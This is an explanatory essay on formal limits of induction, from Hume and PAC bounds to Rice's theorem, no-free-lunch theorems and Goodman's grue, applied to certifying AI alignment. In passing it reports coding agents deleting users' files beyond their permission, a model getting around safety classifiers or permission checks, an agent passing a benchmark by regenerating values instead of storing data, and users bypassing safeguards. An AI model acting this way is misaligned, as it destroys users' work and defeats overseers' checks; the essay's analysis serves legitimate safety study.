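# Which formal limits on induction constrain guarantees about AI alignment

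## What a guarantee about a model's behaviour has to assume

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their developers and users intend. Most evidence about whether a system is aligned comes from observing its behaviour on test tasks. Testers score that behaviour and infer how the system will behave on tasks it has not been given. This inference from observed to unobserved cases is induction. Learning theory, the mathematical study of when induction from data works, contains several impossibility results, which people often cite to argue that nobody can certify an AI system as aligned. Whether the results support that conclusion depends on their assumptions and on what a certificate would have to contain.

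A guarantee, or certificate, is a proved statement that, under named assumptions, a model's failure rate is below a stated level with a stated confidence. Most of the difficulty comes from the assumptions, and philosophers knew about this problem long before there were computers.

### Hume's problem

David Hume gave the classic statement in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), and more briefly in his *Enquiry* of 1748. Every loaf of a certain appearance that a person has eaten has been nourishing, and the person expects the next one to be nourishing too. Hume asked what reasoning leads from the first claim to the second.

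*The Problem of Induction*, Henderson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reconstructs Hume's argument as a dilemma. Inferring that bread will nourish us tomorrow because it has in the past presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, an assumption called the uniformity principle. A purely logical argument for the principle would have to show that denying it leads to a contradiction, but we can conceive of a world in which bread starts to poison people tomorrow. An argument from experience, that nature will go on being uniform because it has been so far, already assumes the principle. Hume recognised no other kind of argument, so he concluded that there is none for the principle. He did not advise people to stop making such inferences, which he attributed to custom, a natural instinct that serves them well. Commentators still disagree about whether he thought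 the resulting beliefs were unjustified or only that they don't come from reasoning.

Induction needs assumptions even if its conclusion only has to be probable. For example, an urn holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion, and each ball drawn is put back before the next draw. If 90 out of 100 draws were white, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability that the next is white at (90 + 1)/(100 + 2), about 0.89. This calculation assumes a fixed proportion of white balls, independent draws, and a prior (a probability for each possible proportion before any draw) that treats all proportions as equally likely. These assumptions are reasonable for an urn, but nobody knows in advance of experience that they hold for bread.

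The mathematician Bruno de Finetti isolated the core of what the calculation borrows. Observations are exchangeable if their order makes no difference to their probability, and he proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from some fixed but unknown distribution. Henderson describes exchangeability as a natural formal version of Hume's assumption that the past resembles the future. So probability theory does not prove the uniformity principle; it gives the principle an exact form and works out what follows for anyone who grants it. Some philosophers, Colin Howson among them, think this is as much of a solution as there is: inductive reasoning is sound relative to its premises, and at least one of those premises is empirical. Statistical guarantees about AI models are sound in this sense and no other. (No-free-lunch theorems concern what is left when the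 premise is missing.)

### The parts of a statistical guarantee

Suppose a language model works as a coding agent. It can edit files and run commands on a developer's machine, but it must not delete files without permission. It has passed 3,000 tests without a failure, and after release it will carry out a million tasks a day.

Such failures do happen. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that in September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit, in a post since deleted, that Anthropic's agent Claude Code had removed 48,218 files from a live project. The agent was rebuilding a test environment. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, it mistook junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere on the disk, for ordinary folders and followed them into the working files. Two months earlier, OpenAI had investigated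 a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 was deleting files. In a statement reposted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained that this mostly happened when the agent had full access and no sandbox, and that the model tried to set up a temporary home directory by redefining the variable that points to the user's home directory, but deleted the user's directory by mistake.

Turning 3,000 clean tests into a guarantee requires the model's weights, tools and instructions to stay fixed, because after an update the test record belongs to a different model. A loss ℓ scores each output from 0 (fine) to 1 (failure). Here it is 1 if the agent deleted a file without permission and 0 otherwise. A distribution D gives the probabilities of different situations, which vary in operating system, repository and request. The risk R is the average loss over D, or R = E[ℓ(x)] for a situation x drawn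 from D. Since this loss is always 0 or 1, R is the probability of an unauthorised deletion on a randomly drawn task.

Testers can't observe R directly. They observe the failure rate in a sample, 0 out of 3,000, and relate it to R by assuming i.i.d. sampling, which means that they drew each case independently from D and that users' tasks come from the same D. Under that assumption, one can prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk lies within ε of the measured rate. Here ε is the permitted error, δ is the maximum probability that the measured rate is off by more than ε, and 1 − δ is the confidence. This is called a "probably approximately correct" or PAC bound, and a short calculation relates ε and δ to the number of tests.

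How small ε needs to be depends on how many tasks the model handles. At a million tasks a day, a guarantee that R is at most 0.001 is compatible with a thousand unauthorised deletions daily, and a guarantee of at most one in a million is compatible with one a day.

Setting δ at 0.05 means that the testing procedure issues a false bound at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that a particular agent that passed has a 95% probability of being within the bound. Henderson reports that the philosopher Ian Hacking drew this distinction, between a procedure that is "usually right" and a conclusion that is credible on each occasion of use. If nearly all of a laboratory's agents were unsafe, it could run a sound procedure and most of the agents that passed could still be unsafe ones that got lucky. Working out the probability for a single agent requires a prior, as with the urn.

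The i.i.d. premise restates the uniformity principle in a form that can be used in calculations. The test results cannot establish it, since all 3,000 come from before release. Drawing the tests from last month's user requests would help a good deal, but next month's requests might still differ. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from self-driving cars. A million miles without a failure is good evidence about the next million, unless human drivers get used to the cars and start driving more aggressively around them. Such a difference between the distribution in testing and the distribution in use is called a distribution shift. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers of powerful AI should assume there will be one, because using such systems itself creates new situations.

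### What an alignment guarantee adds to a claim of competence

Even a claim of competence needs all of these assumptions. "The agent fixes 80% of bugs like these" describes average loss over a distribution of bugs, and it fails in the same way if that distribution changes.

An alignment guarantee, though, concerns intended behaviour, which makes the loss hard to write down. A test suite can largely settle whether a bug is fixed, but whether a deletion was "without permission" depends on what the user meant by "clean this up". *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* (Сизов, 2026) recounts that OpenAI warned of this difficulty two weeks before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, saying that the model tended to treat an action as allowed unless the user had clearly and explicitly ruled it out. A tester who scores only breaches of explicit prohibitions will give 0 to a deletion that the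 user would score as 1, so the two will measure different risks for the same behaviour.

A guarantee about alignment also concerns failures that are rare and severe. Averages are suitable for measuring competence because failures of competence are common enough to count and mostly do about the same harm. Anthropic reported that its monitoring caught the model Mythos 5.1 getting around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That is a low rate, but just under 0.01% would still be nearly a hundred cases per million completions. The 0-or-1 loss also hides severity, because losing a scratch file and losing a production database both score 1. OpenAI does address severe failures of this kind, and gives avoiding data-destructive actions its own heading among the safety measures for GPT-5.3-Codex.

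Testing also misses situations nobody has listed. If no tester thought of Windows junctions, the test distribution gives them probability zero, and neither 3,000 tests nor 3 million will show how the model handles them. Users, unlike random sampling, deliberately look for ways to make a model fail. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and that users found ways round its safeguards within a day.

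### Why proof does not remove the need for induction

Since testing leaves this much to assumption, an alternative is to try to prove from the code that the agent never deletes a file without permission. Such a proof would cover every input, including rare ones, without relying on a sample of inputs.

One common objection is that mathematics forbids proofs about a model's behaviour. In 1953 Henry Rice showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless the property is trivial (true of all programs or of none). The proof relies on Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever deletes the user's files. For any program M, we could write a new program that simulates M without touching any files, then deletes everything if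 the simulation stops. The new program deletes files exactly when M stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, and therefore cannot exist. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this reduction to alignment and adds a more intuitive version, in which a model contains the checker's code, runs it on itself, and does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

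Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that decides a non-trivial behavioural property for every program, but it does not rule out a proof about a particular program. Engineers have proved, for example, that the operating-system kernel seL4 meets its specification. Some writers nonetheless draw broad conclusions from the theorem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that no effective verifier can certify safe behaviour over the full range of inputs, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) includes undecidability in its case that alignment is not solvable.

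Melo and colleagues point out that a developer can start from components proven to have a property and combine them by operations that preserve it, which yields infinitely many systems that provably have the property. The undecidability theorem does not apply to a neural network that always stops, because if its input has L bits, one can in principle check all 2^L inputs. A 300-bit input has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the obstacle there is the amount of computation rather than undecidability. Running a language model in an open-ended loop, as agents do, can bring undecidability back, but capping the number of steps removes it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) proves that no finite set of mechanically checkable rules can clear every safe program without also clearing an unsafe one. This is a worst-case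 result, so a checker could still clear many safe programs.

Filtering a network's outputs is easier than verifying the network. Melo and colleagues describe a judge function that inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. For the coding agent, this could be a small program between the agent and the disk that blocks any delete command without a recorded permission. Proving properties of such a program is ordinary software verification, and it looks like the most practical use of proof in this example.

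Even a perfect proof of this kind leaves two gaps, according to *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026): one between the stated requirements and what people want, and another between the model of the environment and the real environment. In one of the paper's cases, an agent had to speed up a database. It achieved a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on demand instead of storing them, since nobody had specified that a database must store what clients give it.

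The file example has both gaps. A filter on delete commands doesn't stop an agent from overwriting a file with an empty one. In a model of the disk where every folder contains its own files, one can prove that an agent that deletes only inside the test folder leaves everything else intact. The proof is valid, but its conclusion is false on a machine with junctions. Adding junctions to the model fixes this case, but the larger model could still differ from the real machine in other ways.

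Krentsel and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. They allow exceptions, such as an 8-bit adder whose only requirement is a correct sum, where one can list every input and close both gaps. It is hard to see how a coding agent on strangers' computers could be such an exception.

Better proof software does not remove the need for assumptions. *AutoAssumption* (2026) describes a system that uses the proof checker Lean in a search for new algorithms. It notes that Lean checks a proof against the formal problem statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement matches the problem as the field understands it. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), a program learns the rules of small puzzle environments by acting in them, then proves claims in Lean about what is reachable, including by sequences of actions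 it has never tried. The proofs hold under the learned rules, and only further interaction can test whether those rules fit the environment. That test relies on induction about the environment rather than the agent.

Dalrymple and colleagues have set out an ambitious programme for proof-based safety. It combines a safety specification, a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, and a verifier that checks those predicted effects against the specification. A specification about outputs alone ("never issues a delete command") needs no world model, but whether an output is harmful usually depends on its effects. Engineers can write the world model by hand for an aircraft controller. For systems that deal with human users or the economy, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that it will often have to be machine-learned, and they acknowledge that many learning methods make confident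 but wrong predictions in novel situations. They therefore include the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most p at each of n steps, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − p)^n. If p is one in ten thousand and n is a thousand, this lower bound is about 0.90. The value of p can only come from data.

Defenders of guarantees based on a world model can fairly reply that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least puts those beliefs in writing. Software can also check a written assumption, such as "no junctions in this folder", before it deletes anything. As of June 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that existing methods of this kind could not give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems.

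### Three questions to put to an impossibility result

Dependence on premises about the world is not peculiar to AI. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Hume's problem was equally unsolved at both dates. A limit on induction can be perfectly real and still leave room for well-founded confidence, so for each result that people cite against alignment guarantees it is worth asking:

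- Does the model that someone wants to certify meet the result's premises?
- Does the result apply equally to a spam filter, a drug trial or a bridge?
- Is the remedy that those fields use available here?

A general limit applies equally to any system that people judge from data. If it ruled out certifying an aligned model, it would also rule out approving a drug. Regulators do approve drugs, so the interesting question is how they deal with the limit. A limit is specific to alignment if its premise holds, or its usual remedy is missing, mainly when the question is whether an AI system is aligned. The remedies differ a lot between fields. A spam filter's owner retrains it on recent mail and accepts some errors, drug trials assign patients at random, and bridge engineers add a safety margin to what a well-tested theory of loads requires.

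Rice's theorem is a general limit, and a fairly mild one. It assumes an arbitrary program with no bound on its running time, and a coding agent with a step limit does not meet that assumption. It also applies to a spam filter's code as much as to an agent's. Software engineers can work around it by writing programs with their proofs in mind. That works for the filter around the coding agent, but not for the network inside, because the network's weights came from training rather than from a programmer who could say why each part is there.

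## No-free-lunch theorems and what they average over

Unlike Rice's theorem, which concerns proofs about programs, the no-free-lunch theorems concern learning from data. They are the closest thing in mathematics to Hume's argument about bread. David Wolpert, who published the best-known version in 1996, has written that all algorithms are equivalent "on average", where the average runs over every possible world. People often drop that qualification and sum up the theorems as "all learning algorithms are equally good". If that were true, nobody could have a reason to trust a trained model. We can write out the average in full for a small enough example.

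### Eight histories of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine someone who eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time, before tasting it, whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only the record of earlier mornings. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A prediction rule specifies one guess for the first morning, one for each of the two possible records on the second, and one for each of the four on the third. Each of these seven guesses can be T or N, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible rules.

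One method always predicts T. Another predicts T on the first day, then predicts that each day will be the same as the day before.

| Wrong guesses | "Always T" | "Same as yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | TTT | TTT |
| 1 | NTT, TNT, TTN | NNN, TNN, TTN |
| 2 | NNT, NTN, TNN | NTT, TNT, NNT |
| 3 | NNN | NTN |

The histories are arranged differently in the two columns, but the counts in both are one, three, three and one. The counts are the same for all 128 rules, because each history produces a different pattern of right and wrong guesses under a given rule, and there are exactly eight such patterns. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule has an expected error of 1/2, whether it expects the past to continue or expects the opposite.

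### Wolpert's theorem and the textbook theorem

Suppose a learner classifies bowls of oatmeal by three yes-or-no features (hot, bright, smelly), so that there are eight kinds of bowl, and it has tasted six of them. With two possible labels, there are four ways to label the two remaining kinds. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both in one case, wrong about both in another, and right about one in the other two, so its error on the untasted kinds, averaged over the four cases, is 1/2.

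Wolpert's theorem generalises this. A learner is any function that takes a set of labelled examples and returns a classifier. A task specifies, for each possible input x, the probability p(x) that the correct label is 1. The uniform average draws each p(x) independently, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. Wolpert measures off-training-set risk, the error rate on inputs that were not among the examples. For every learner, every sample smaller than the domain and every distribution over inputs, the expected off-training-set risk under this average is exactly 1/2. The theorem assumes a loss that scores each answer as simply right or wrong, and it can fail for others. (That is a real restriction if some failures are much worse than others, as with deleted files.)

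Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, state a version that does not involve an average. For any learner for yes-or-no classification and any sample size smaller than half the size of the domain, there is a task on which some classifier makes no errors, but this learner's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalized the proof so that a computer can check it.

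The proof considers 2m equally likely inputs and all 2²ᵐ ways of labelling them. A sample of m examples leaves at least half the inputs unseen, and on each unseen input the learner is wrong for half of the labellings. Averaged over labellings, its error is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. At least one labelling must give an average error this high, and that labelling is the hard task in the theorem. An error that averages at least 1/4 and never exceeds 1 must reach 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, since otherwise the average would be below 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8, which is 1/4. *Understanding Machine Learning (II)*, an online commentary on the textbook, notes that the domain must be much larger than the sample. Any learner that deals with ordinary language easily meets this requirement.

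Wolpert's theorem states that all learners perform equally well under the uniform average. The textbook theorem uses that average only to find one bad task. Its conclusion is that each learner does badly on some task that another learner handles perfectly.

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves results that use no probability distribution over worlds. His learners predict an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. Suppose a method succeeds if every prediction is right from some point on. Then the method and the digits up to its last mistake determine the rest of the sequence. There are only countably many finite strings of digits but uncountably many infinite sequences, so every method succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. This is less serious than it sounds, because nearly all of those sequences are patternless noise that nobody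 needs to predict. Belot also quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that for every learning machine, another can learn everything the first can and more. In that setting no machine is best, but some are strictly better than others.

### Why the uniform average rules out learning

Treating every possible world as equally likely is a very strong assumption, even though it looks neutral. In the urn example, Laplace treated every *proportion* of white balls as equally likely, so a sample of mostly white balls led him to expect another. If he had treated every *sequence* of colours as equally likely, each draw would be an independent toss of a fair coin, and the probability of white would stay at 1/2 after 90 white balls or after a million. George Boole made much the same point about a bag of balls in 1854. The prior over sequences even satisfies de Finetti's condition of exchangeability,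 since the order of the draws makes no difference. But it puts all its weight on a proportion of one half, so no draws can change the estimate.

Wolpert's average does the same to every unseen input. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao, Gordon and Spears, who concluded that the uniform distribution defines a random universe "in which learning is impossible". They also cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who noted that a uniform distribution over infinite sequences gives probability 1 to sequences that no computer program could produce. Someone who adopts this distribution is certain in advance that the world has no pattern a program could capture, and we would expect all learners to do equally badly in such a world.

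Wolpert's reply is better than his critics sometimes allow. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), he denies ever recommending the uniform distribution. He uses it to show what mathematics can establish about learners before anyone makes an assumption about the world. A learner's performance depends on how well its guesses match the actual distribution of tasks. Knowing only that this distribution is not uniform doesn't show which learner will do well, because a non-uniform distribution could favour any learner, including a silly one. Wolpert also proves that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible distributions of problems.

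Wolpert's favourite example is cross-validation, the standard way of choosing between learning algorithms. It involves training each candidate on part of the data, testing it on the rest, and keeping the one with the fewest errors. He compares this with a method that keeps the candidate with the most errors. By his theorem, the two methods perform equally well on average over all possible tasks. He admits that it is difficult to produce a task on which the second method does better, and that nobody would want to use it. He argues that this preference must correspond to some assumption about the world, and that no one has managed to write that assumption down.

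Sterkenburg and Grünwald are not persuaded by the step up to averages over distributions, because this is another uniform average, one level higher, and the same objection applies. They also question what a probability distribution over whole worlds would mean. If it describes someone's beliefs, few statisticians would now defend the uniform distribution as the uniquely rational choice. If it describes physical chances, Wolpert must explain the process that generates worlds. They therefore place the burden of proof on Wolpert, who places it on anyone who prefers one learner to another.

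Both sides seem partly right. Mathematics alone does not single out the good learners, but this does not mean that there are none. Both sides accept the weaker claim that no learning method can succeed on every task that some method could learn. Every learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a preference for one pattern over another that fits the same data.

### Guarantees relative to a model class

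If a bias is unavoidable, the user can supply it openly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model class (a list of candidate classifiers). Empirical risk minimisation, for example, cannot run until someone has chosen a class, from which it picks the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the training data.

The guarantee then holds relative to that choice. For any distribution of data, with n independently drawn examples and a finite class F, the classifier with the fewest training errors has an expected risk at most √(ln|F| / 2n) above that of the best one in F. For a million classifiers and 10,000 examples, that is about 2.6 percentage points. Reversing the argument shows that a learner who picks the classifier with the *most* training errors ends up near the worst in the class. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee relative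 to the algorithms it compares, and picking the algorithm with the highest cross-validation error converges on the worst of them.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain in an appendix why this is consistent with Wolpert's theorem, under which picking the best fit and picking the worst fit do equally well. In Wolpert's random world, the best and the worst classifier in the class both have an error close to 1/2, so it makes no difference which of them a learner approaches. More generally, given enough data, picking the worst fit can beat picking the best fit only if the whole class is useless. Someone who has reason to believe that the class contains a good classifier therefore has reason to pick the best fit.

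This moves the problem to the choice of class, as they acknowledge. The large neural networks behind current AI systems can represent almost any continuous function of their input, so assuming that some setting of the weights does well assumes almost nothing. Training usually ends at zero error on the training data, which a vast number of weight settings achieve. Which of them the network reaches depends on the training procedure, which tends towards solutions that are simple in various technical senses. That tendency is the effective bias, and no one has written it down as a list of candidates.

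### How simple real data are

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this bias and the corresponding regularity in the world. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that outputs it. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program prints them. A typical sequence of coin flips has no description much shorter than itself. Fewer than one in 500 random bit strings of a given length can be shortened by at least ten bits.

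No algorithm can compute this complexity in general, but compressing a file gives an upper bound. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes, including the decompression program. After randomly shuffling the same data, they could compress it only to 837 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes. If the reviews had come from a uniform distribution, the probability of compressing them that far would have been less than 1 in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion, so a uniform distribution is not a plausible source.

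Learning also depends on the labels being compressible. A trained classifier compresses them, since someone who has the inputs and the classifier needs to store only corrections to its predictions. Goldblum and colleagues show that this saves space on most of the tabular datasets and on the image datasets they tried, even counting the size of the network. They also prove a no-free-lunch theorem that if the labels are random, no classifier much smaller than the dataset can fit them appreciably better than guessing.

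The remaining experiments concern whether networks are biased towards simple patterns. One experiment used tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays. Each row was turned into an image with one pixel per feature, and image-recognition networks were trained on these images. The networks did well even though their design relies on neighbouring pixels being related, which has no meaning for this data. A bound on test error that depends only on how far the trained network can be compressed came close to the measured error.

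Another experiment measured the probability that versions of GPT-3 gave to number sequences generated by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which yields 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence got longer, and the largest version favoured simple sequences more than the smallest did.

They found a preference for simplicity even in untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights. This is their most striking claim, but the size of the effect depends on the test. The preference was strong for strings of ten symbols. For strings of a hundred, the average complexity was 98.00 for the untrained base model, compared with 98.36 for the uniform distribution. That difference is tiny, though with 100,000 samples from each, it is clearly not due to chance. Training lowered the average to 60.8 for the base model and 46.3 for the large one, so most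 of the preference in this test came from the training text.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can cover a wide range of tasks. When they combined a small image network with a large one and penalised reliance on the large one, the combination matched the better of the two on CIFAR-10 (93.9%) and ImageNet (81.1%), though it lost about three points to the small network on CIFAR-100. They also calculate that someone could select the best of 100 million models on 20,000 validation examples and, with 99% confidence, find its true error within 3.4 percentage points of the measured one. (The formula they give actually yields 2.4.)

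The paper describes several of its experiments as proofs of concept and notes that nobody can prove facts about real-world datasets mathematically. Its case for simplicity is inductive, so it doesn't answer Hume's problem of induction, but it does show that the uniform average describes a world very unlike the one people collect data from.

### Learning a task and testing a finished model

Certifying the coding agent from the previous section is a more modest problem than learning, which requires turning whatever data the learner receives into a good classifier for whatever task it faces. The agent's training is over, and the tester only wants to know its failure rate R over the distribution D of tasks. If the test tasks are drawn independently from D, the measured rate settles near R as the number of tests grows, and ordinary sampling bounds describe how quickly. This holds whatever the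 shape of D, even if the failures follow no pattern that a learner could find.

Testing on a random sample works even in Wolpert's random world, where learning is hopeless. Suppose coin flips determine the labels of a trillion kinds of oatmeal. Any classifier trained on a few thousand of them will mislabel about half of the rest. A tester who draws a thousand bowls at random will correctly measure an error rate of about 50%.

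Wolpert counts only errors on inputs outside the data, because repeating an answer already seen is no achievement, whereas sampling bounds count errors on all inputs. The difference is usually negligible. With 40 yes-or-no features there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a result that, if all of them are equally likely and the sample has fewer than a million examples, the two expected error rates differ by less than about one in a million. Wolpert still calls it "simply wrong" to conclude that a guarantee for one is a guarantee for the other, however large the domain is.

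His objection is that a sampling bound holds the world fixed and averages over the samples a tester might have drawn, whereas an actual tester has one known sample and an unknown world. To get from that sample to a probability about the world, the tester needs a prior. Under the uniform prior, test results carry no information about untested inputs.

For the coding agent, that prior means believing that a separate fair coin flip decides, for each possible task, whether the agent deletes files without permission. After 3,000 clean tests on different tasks, someone with this belief would still give the next new task a 50% chance of an unauthorised deletion. This is consistent with the sampling bound, which allows for flukes. Such an agent would pass all 3,000 tests with a probability of about 1 in 10⁹⁰³, and someone certain of the prior has to regard the clean record as a fluke of this kind.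 Anyone less certain would take that record as overwhelming evidence against the prior.

Wolpert's argument therefore widens the gap Hacking described between a procedure that is usually right and a conclusion that is credible in a particular case, but it does not make the procedure less reliable. The choice of prior could matter a lot in practice if someone had a specific reason to think the agent behaves differently on tasks outside the test. That reason would have to come from facts about the agent, which a no-free-lunch theorem does not provide.

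### What writers on AI safety take from the theorems

Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy's survey of impossibility results in AI (preprint 2021; *ACM Computing Surveys*, 2023) sorts the results by mechanism into five groups: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. The grouping is useful because arguments that alignment is impossible often conflate several of these mechanisms. Undecidability belongs under deduction, while a check that would take longer than the age of the universe belongs under intractability. The no-free-lunch theorems fit most naturally under induction.

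Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude from the deductive results that there can be no 100% guarantee of security, though a statistical certificate doesn't offer one anyway. They also warn that some of the theorems are too specific or depend on implicit assumptions that limit their application. The uniform average is one such assumption.

Some recent impossibility arguments do not need the no-free-lunch theorems. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* combines undecidability with a result that checking the safety of fixed, finite systems is possible in principle but intractable in the worst case. Wolpert's theorems add no support to this argument, and rejecting their uniform average does not answer it.

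*The Alignment Trap* (2025) includes a theorem under the heading "No Universal Alignment Technique". The order of the quantifiers matters in any such claim, because "for every technique there is a system on which it fails" does not imply "there is a system on which every technique fails". In the textbook no-free-lunch theorem, for example, the task that defeats one learner is by construction one that another learner gets completely right. A developer needs only a technique that works on the system being built, not a universal one.

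Alignment training is learning from a finite number of examples, and no learner generalises well without assumptions about the task. The simplest no-free-lunch argument about alignment concludes from these two facts that nobody can know how the trained model will behave on new cases. That conclusion follows only if no assumption about the task could ever be warranted, in which case regulators could not justify approving drugs on the basis of clinical trials either.

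*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) accepts that the theorems, read strictly, become technicalities under reasonable assumptions about the task, but it draws from them the more general structural lesson that any procedure for deciding whether one's assumptions are adequate has assumptions of its own. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the related point in 1955 that even if the future will resemble the past, someone still has to choose the respects in which it will do so, and induction cannot certify that choice. The lesson is correct, but it restates Hume's regress, which the theorems do not make any worse. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that the chain of assumptions soon leads outside machine learning, to things that people believe on other grounds.

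The no-free-lunch theorems concern learning problems, so they are also no evidence that a particular trained model has hidden failures. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish a learning problem on which a learner generalises poorly from an unusual or hostile input on which a trained model fails. When a prompt gets a language model past its safeguards, the model has failed on an input, and explaining that failure requires facts about the model and its training.

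By the three questions from the previous section, the textbook theorem is a general limit. An alignment-trained model meets its premise, since the examples cover far less than half of the possible inputs, but so does a spam filter. The two may differ in the remedy, which is a bias that suits the task. There is good evidence that a preference for simple patterns suits spam, images and airline delays. But none of the datasets that Goldblum and colleagues compressed records what a user would have wanted an agent to do in an unforeseen situation. "Don't delete anything the user wants to keep" and "don't delete anything the tester will check" may fit the same training examples, and a learner that prefers simplicity will pick whichever is simpler for it to represent, which the theorems don't determine.

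## Do misaligned functions outnumber aligned ones?

Two rules can agree on every case seen so far and disagree later, as the two about deleting files might. Such rules are easy to produce, and Goodman devised a general method for making them. He called the problem they raise the new riddle of induction.

### Green and grue

A gemologist has examined many emeralds before some time t, and all of them were green. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before t, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald the gemologist has examined is therefore grue as well as green, so these observations support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". The two hypotheses make different predictions about the first emerald that anyone examines after t. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* notes that we could define infinitely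 many words like this, each with its own incompatible prediction.

Whether a colour word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we treat as basic. The definition of "grue" mentions one if we start with "green" and "blue". Goodman defined "bleen" in the same way with the colours swapped, and for someone whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", "green" means "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen". The two languages are symmetrical, so we can't reject grue for mentioning a date, and no other rule about grammar or meaning can choose between them. Goodman thought we favour green because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more past predictions. That describes how we choose, and he didn't think anyone could demand a deeper justification.

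### Arvan's proof

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, applied the riddle to language models in the journal *AI & Society* and concluded that reliable alignment is provably impossible. A model's function, here, is the complete rule that takes it from inputs to outputs, including inputs it has never received. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A language model is too complex for anyone to read its function off its weights, so researchers must infer it by observing the model's outputs and the activity inside the network.
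2. These observations are finite and cover a tiny part of what the model could meet. No safety test, for example, has given a model real power over humanity.
3. For every aligned function that fits the observations, infinitely many misaligned ones fit equally well, because they match it until some future time or condition and then depart from it.
4. However much evidence has come in, misalignment is therefore always vastly more probable than alignment.

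Arvan (2025) compares two functions in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an article for a general audience. A model with the first function tells humans the truth. A model with the second tells them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lies. All evidence from before that date fits both functions.

Step 1 fairly describes current practice, but it isn't logically necessary. A finished model's weights are a finite object that its developer can examine, unlike an emerald's future colour, which a gemologist can't observe in advance. Nobody can test every pair of numbers that a processor might divide, so after a division bug cost Intel $475 million in 1994, the company turned to proving properties of its circuits from their design. Neural networks are much harder to analyse than division circuits, so for now step 1 mostly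 holds.

The problem with step 3 is that infinitely many aligned functions also fit the record. Any one of them could be changed to switch to British spelling on some future date, which gives another aligned function for every date. Comparing two infinite sets in this way doesn't produce a ratio. But a model with a maximum input length has only finitely many possible inputs, and in that case Arvan's intuition is sound. If half of the possible replies to each of 1,000 untested prompts are acceptable, only one function in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ gives an acceptable reply to all of them.

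Even so, step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, and three different conclusions are easy to run together here:

- *Nobody can rule out misalignment with certainty from a finite record.* This requires only one misaligned function that fits the record, and Goodman's recipe supplies it.
- *Misalignment is more likely than alignment.* This requires a measure over functions, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each set of functions, and the measure has to favour the misaligned ones.
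- *No evidence can make misalignment less likely.* This requires a measure that goes on favouring misaligned functions whatever anyone observes.

Arvan's argument establishes the point about certainty, but that doesn't weaken statistical guarantees, which were never meant to provide certainty. The other two conclusions depend on the measure.

### Why a count is not a probability

Arvan needs something like the principle of indifference to get from "most functions that fit are misaligned" to "this model is probably misaligned". Under that principle, we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them.

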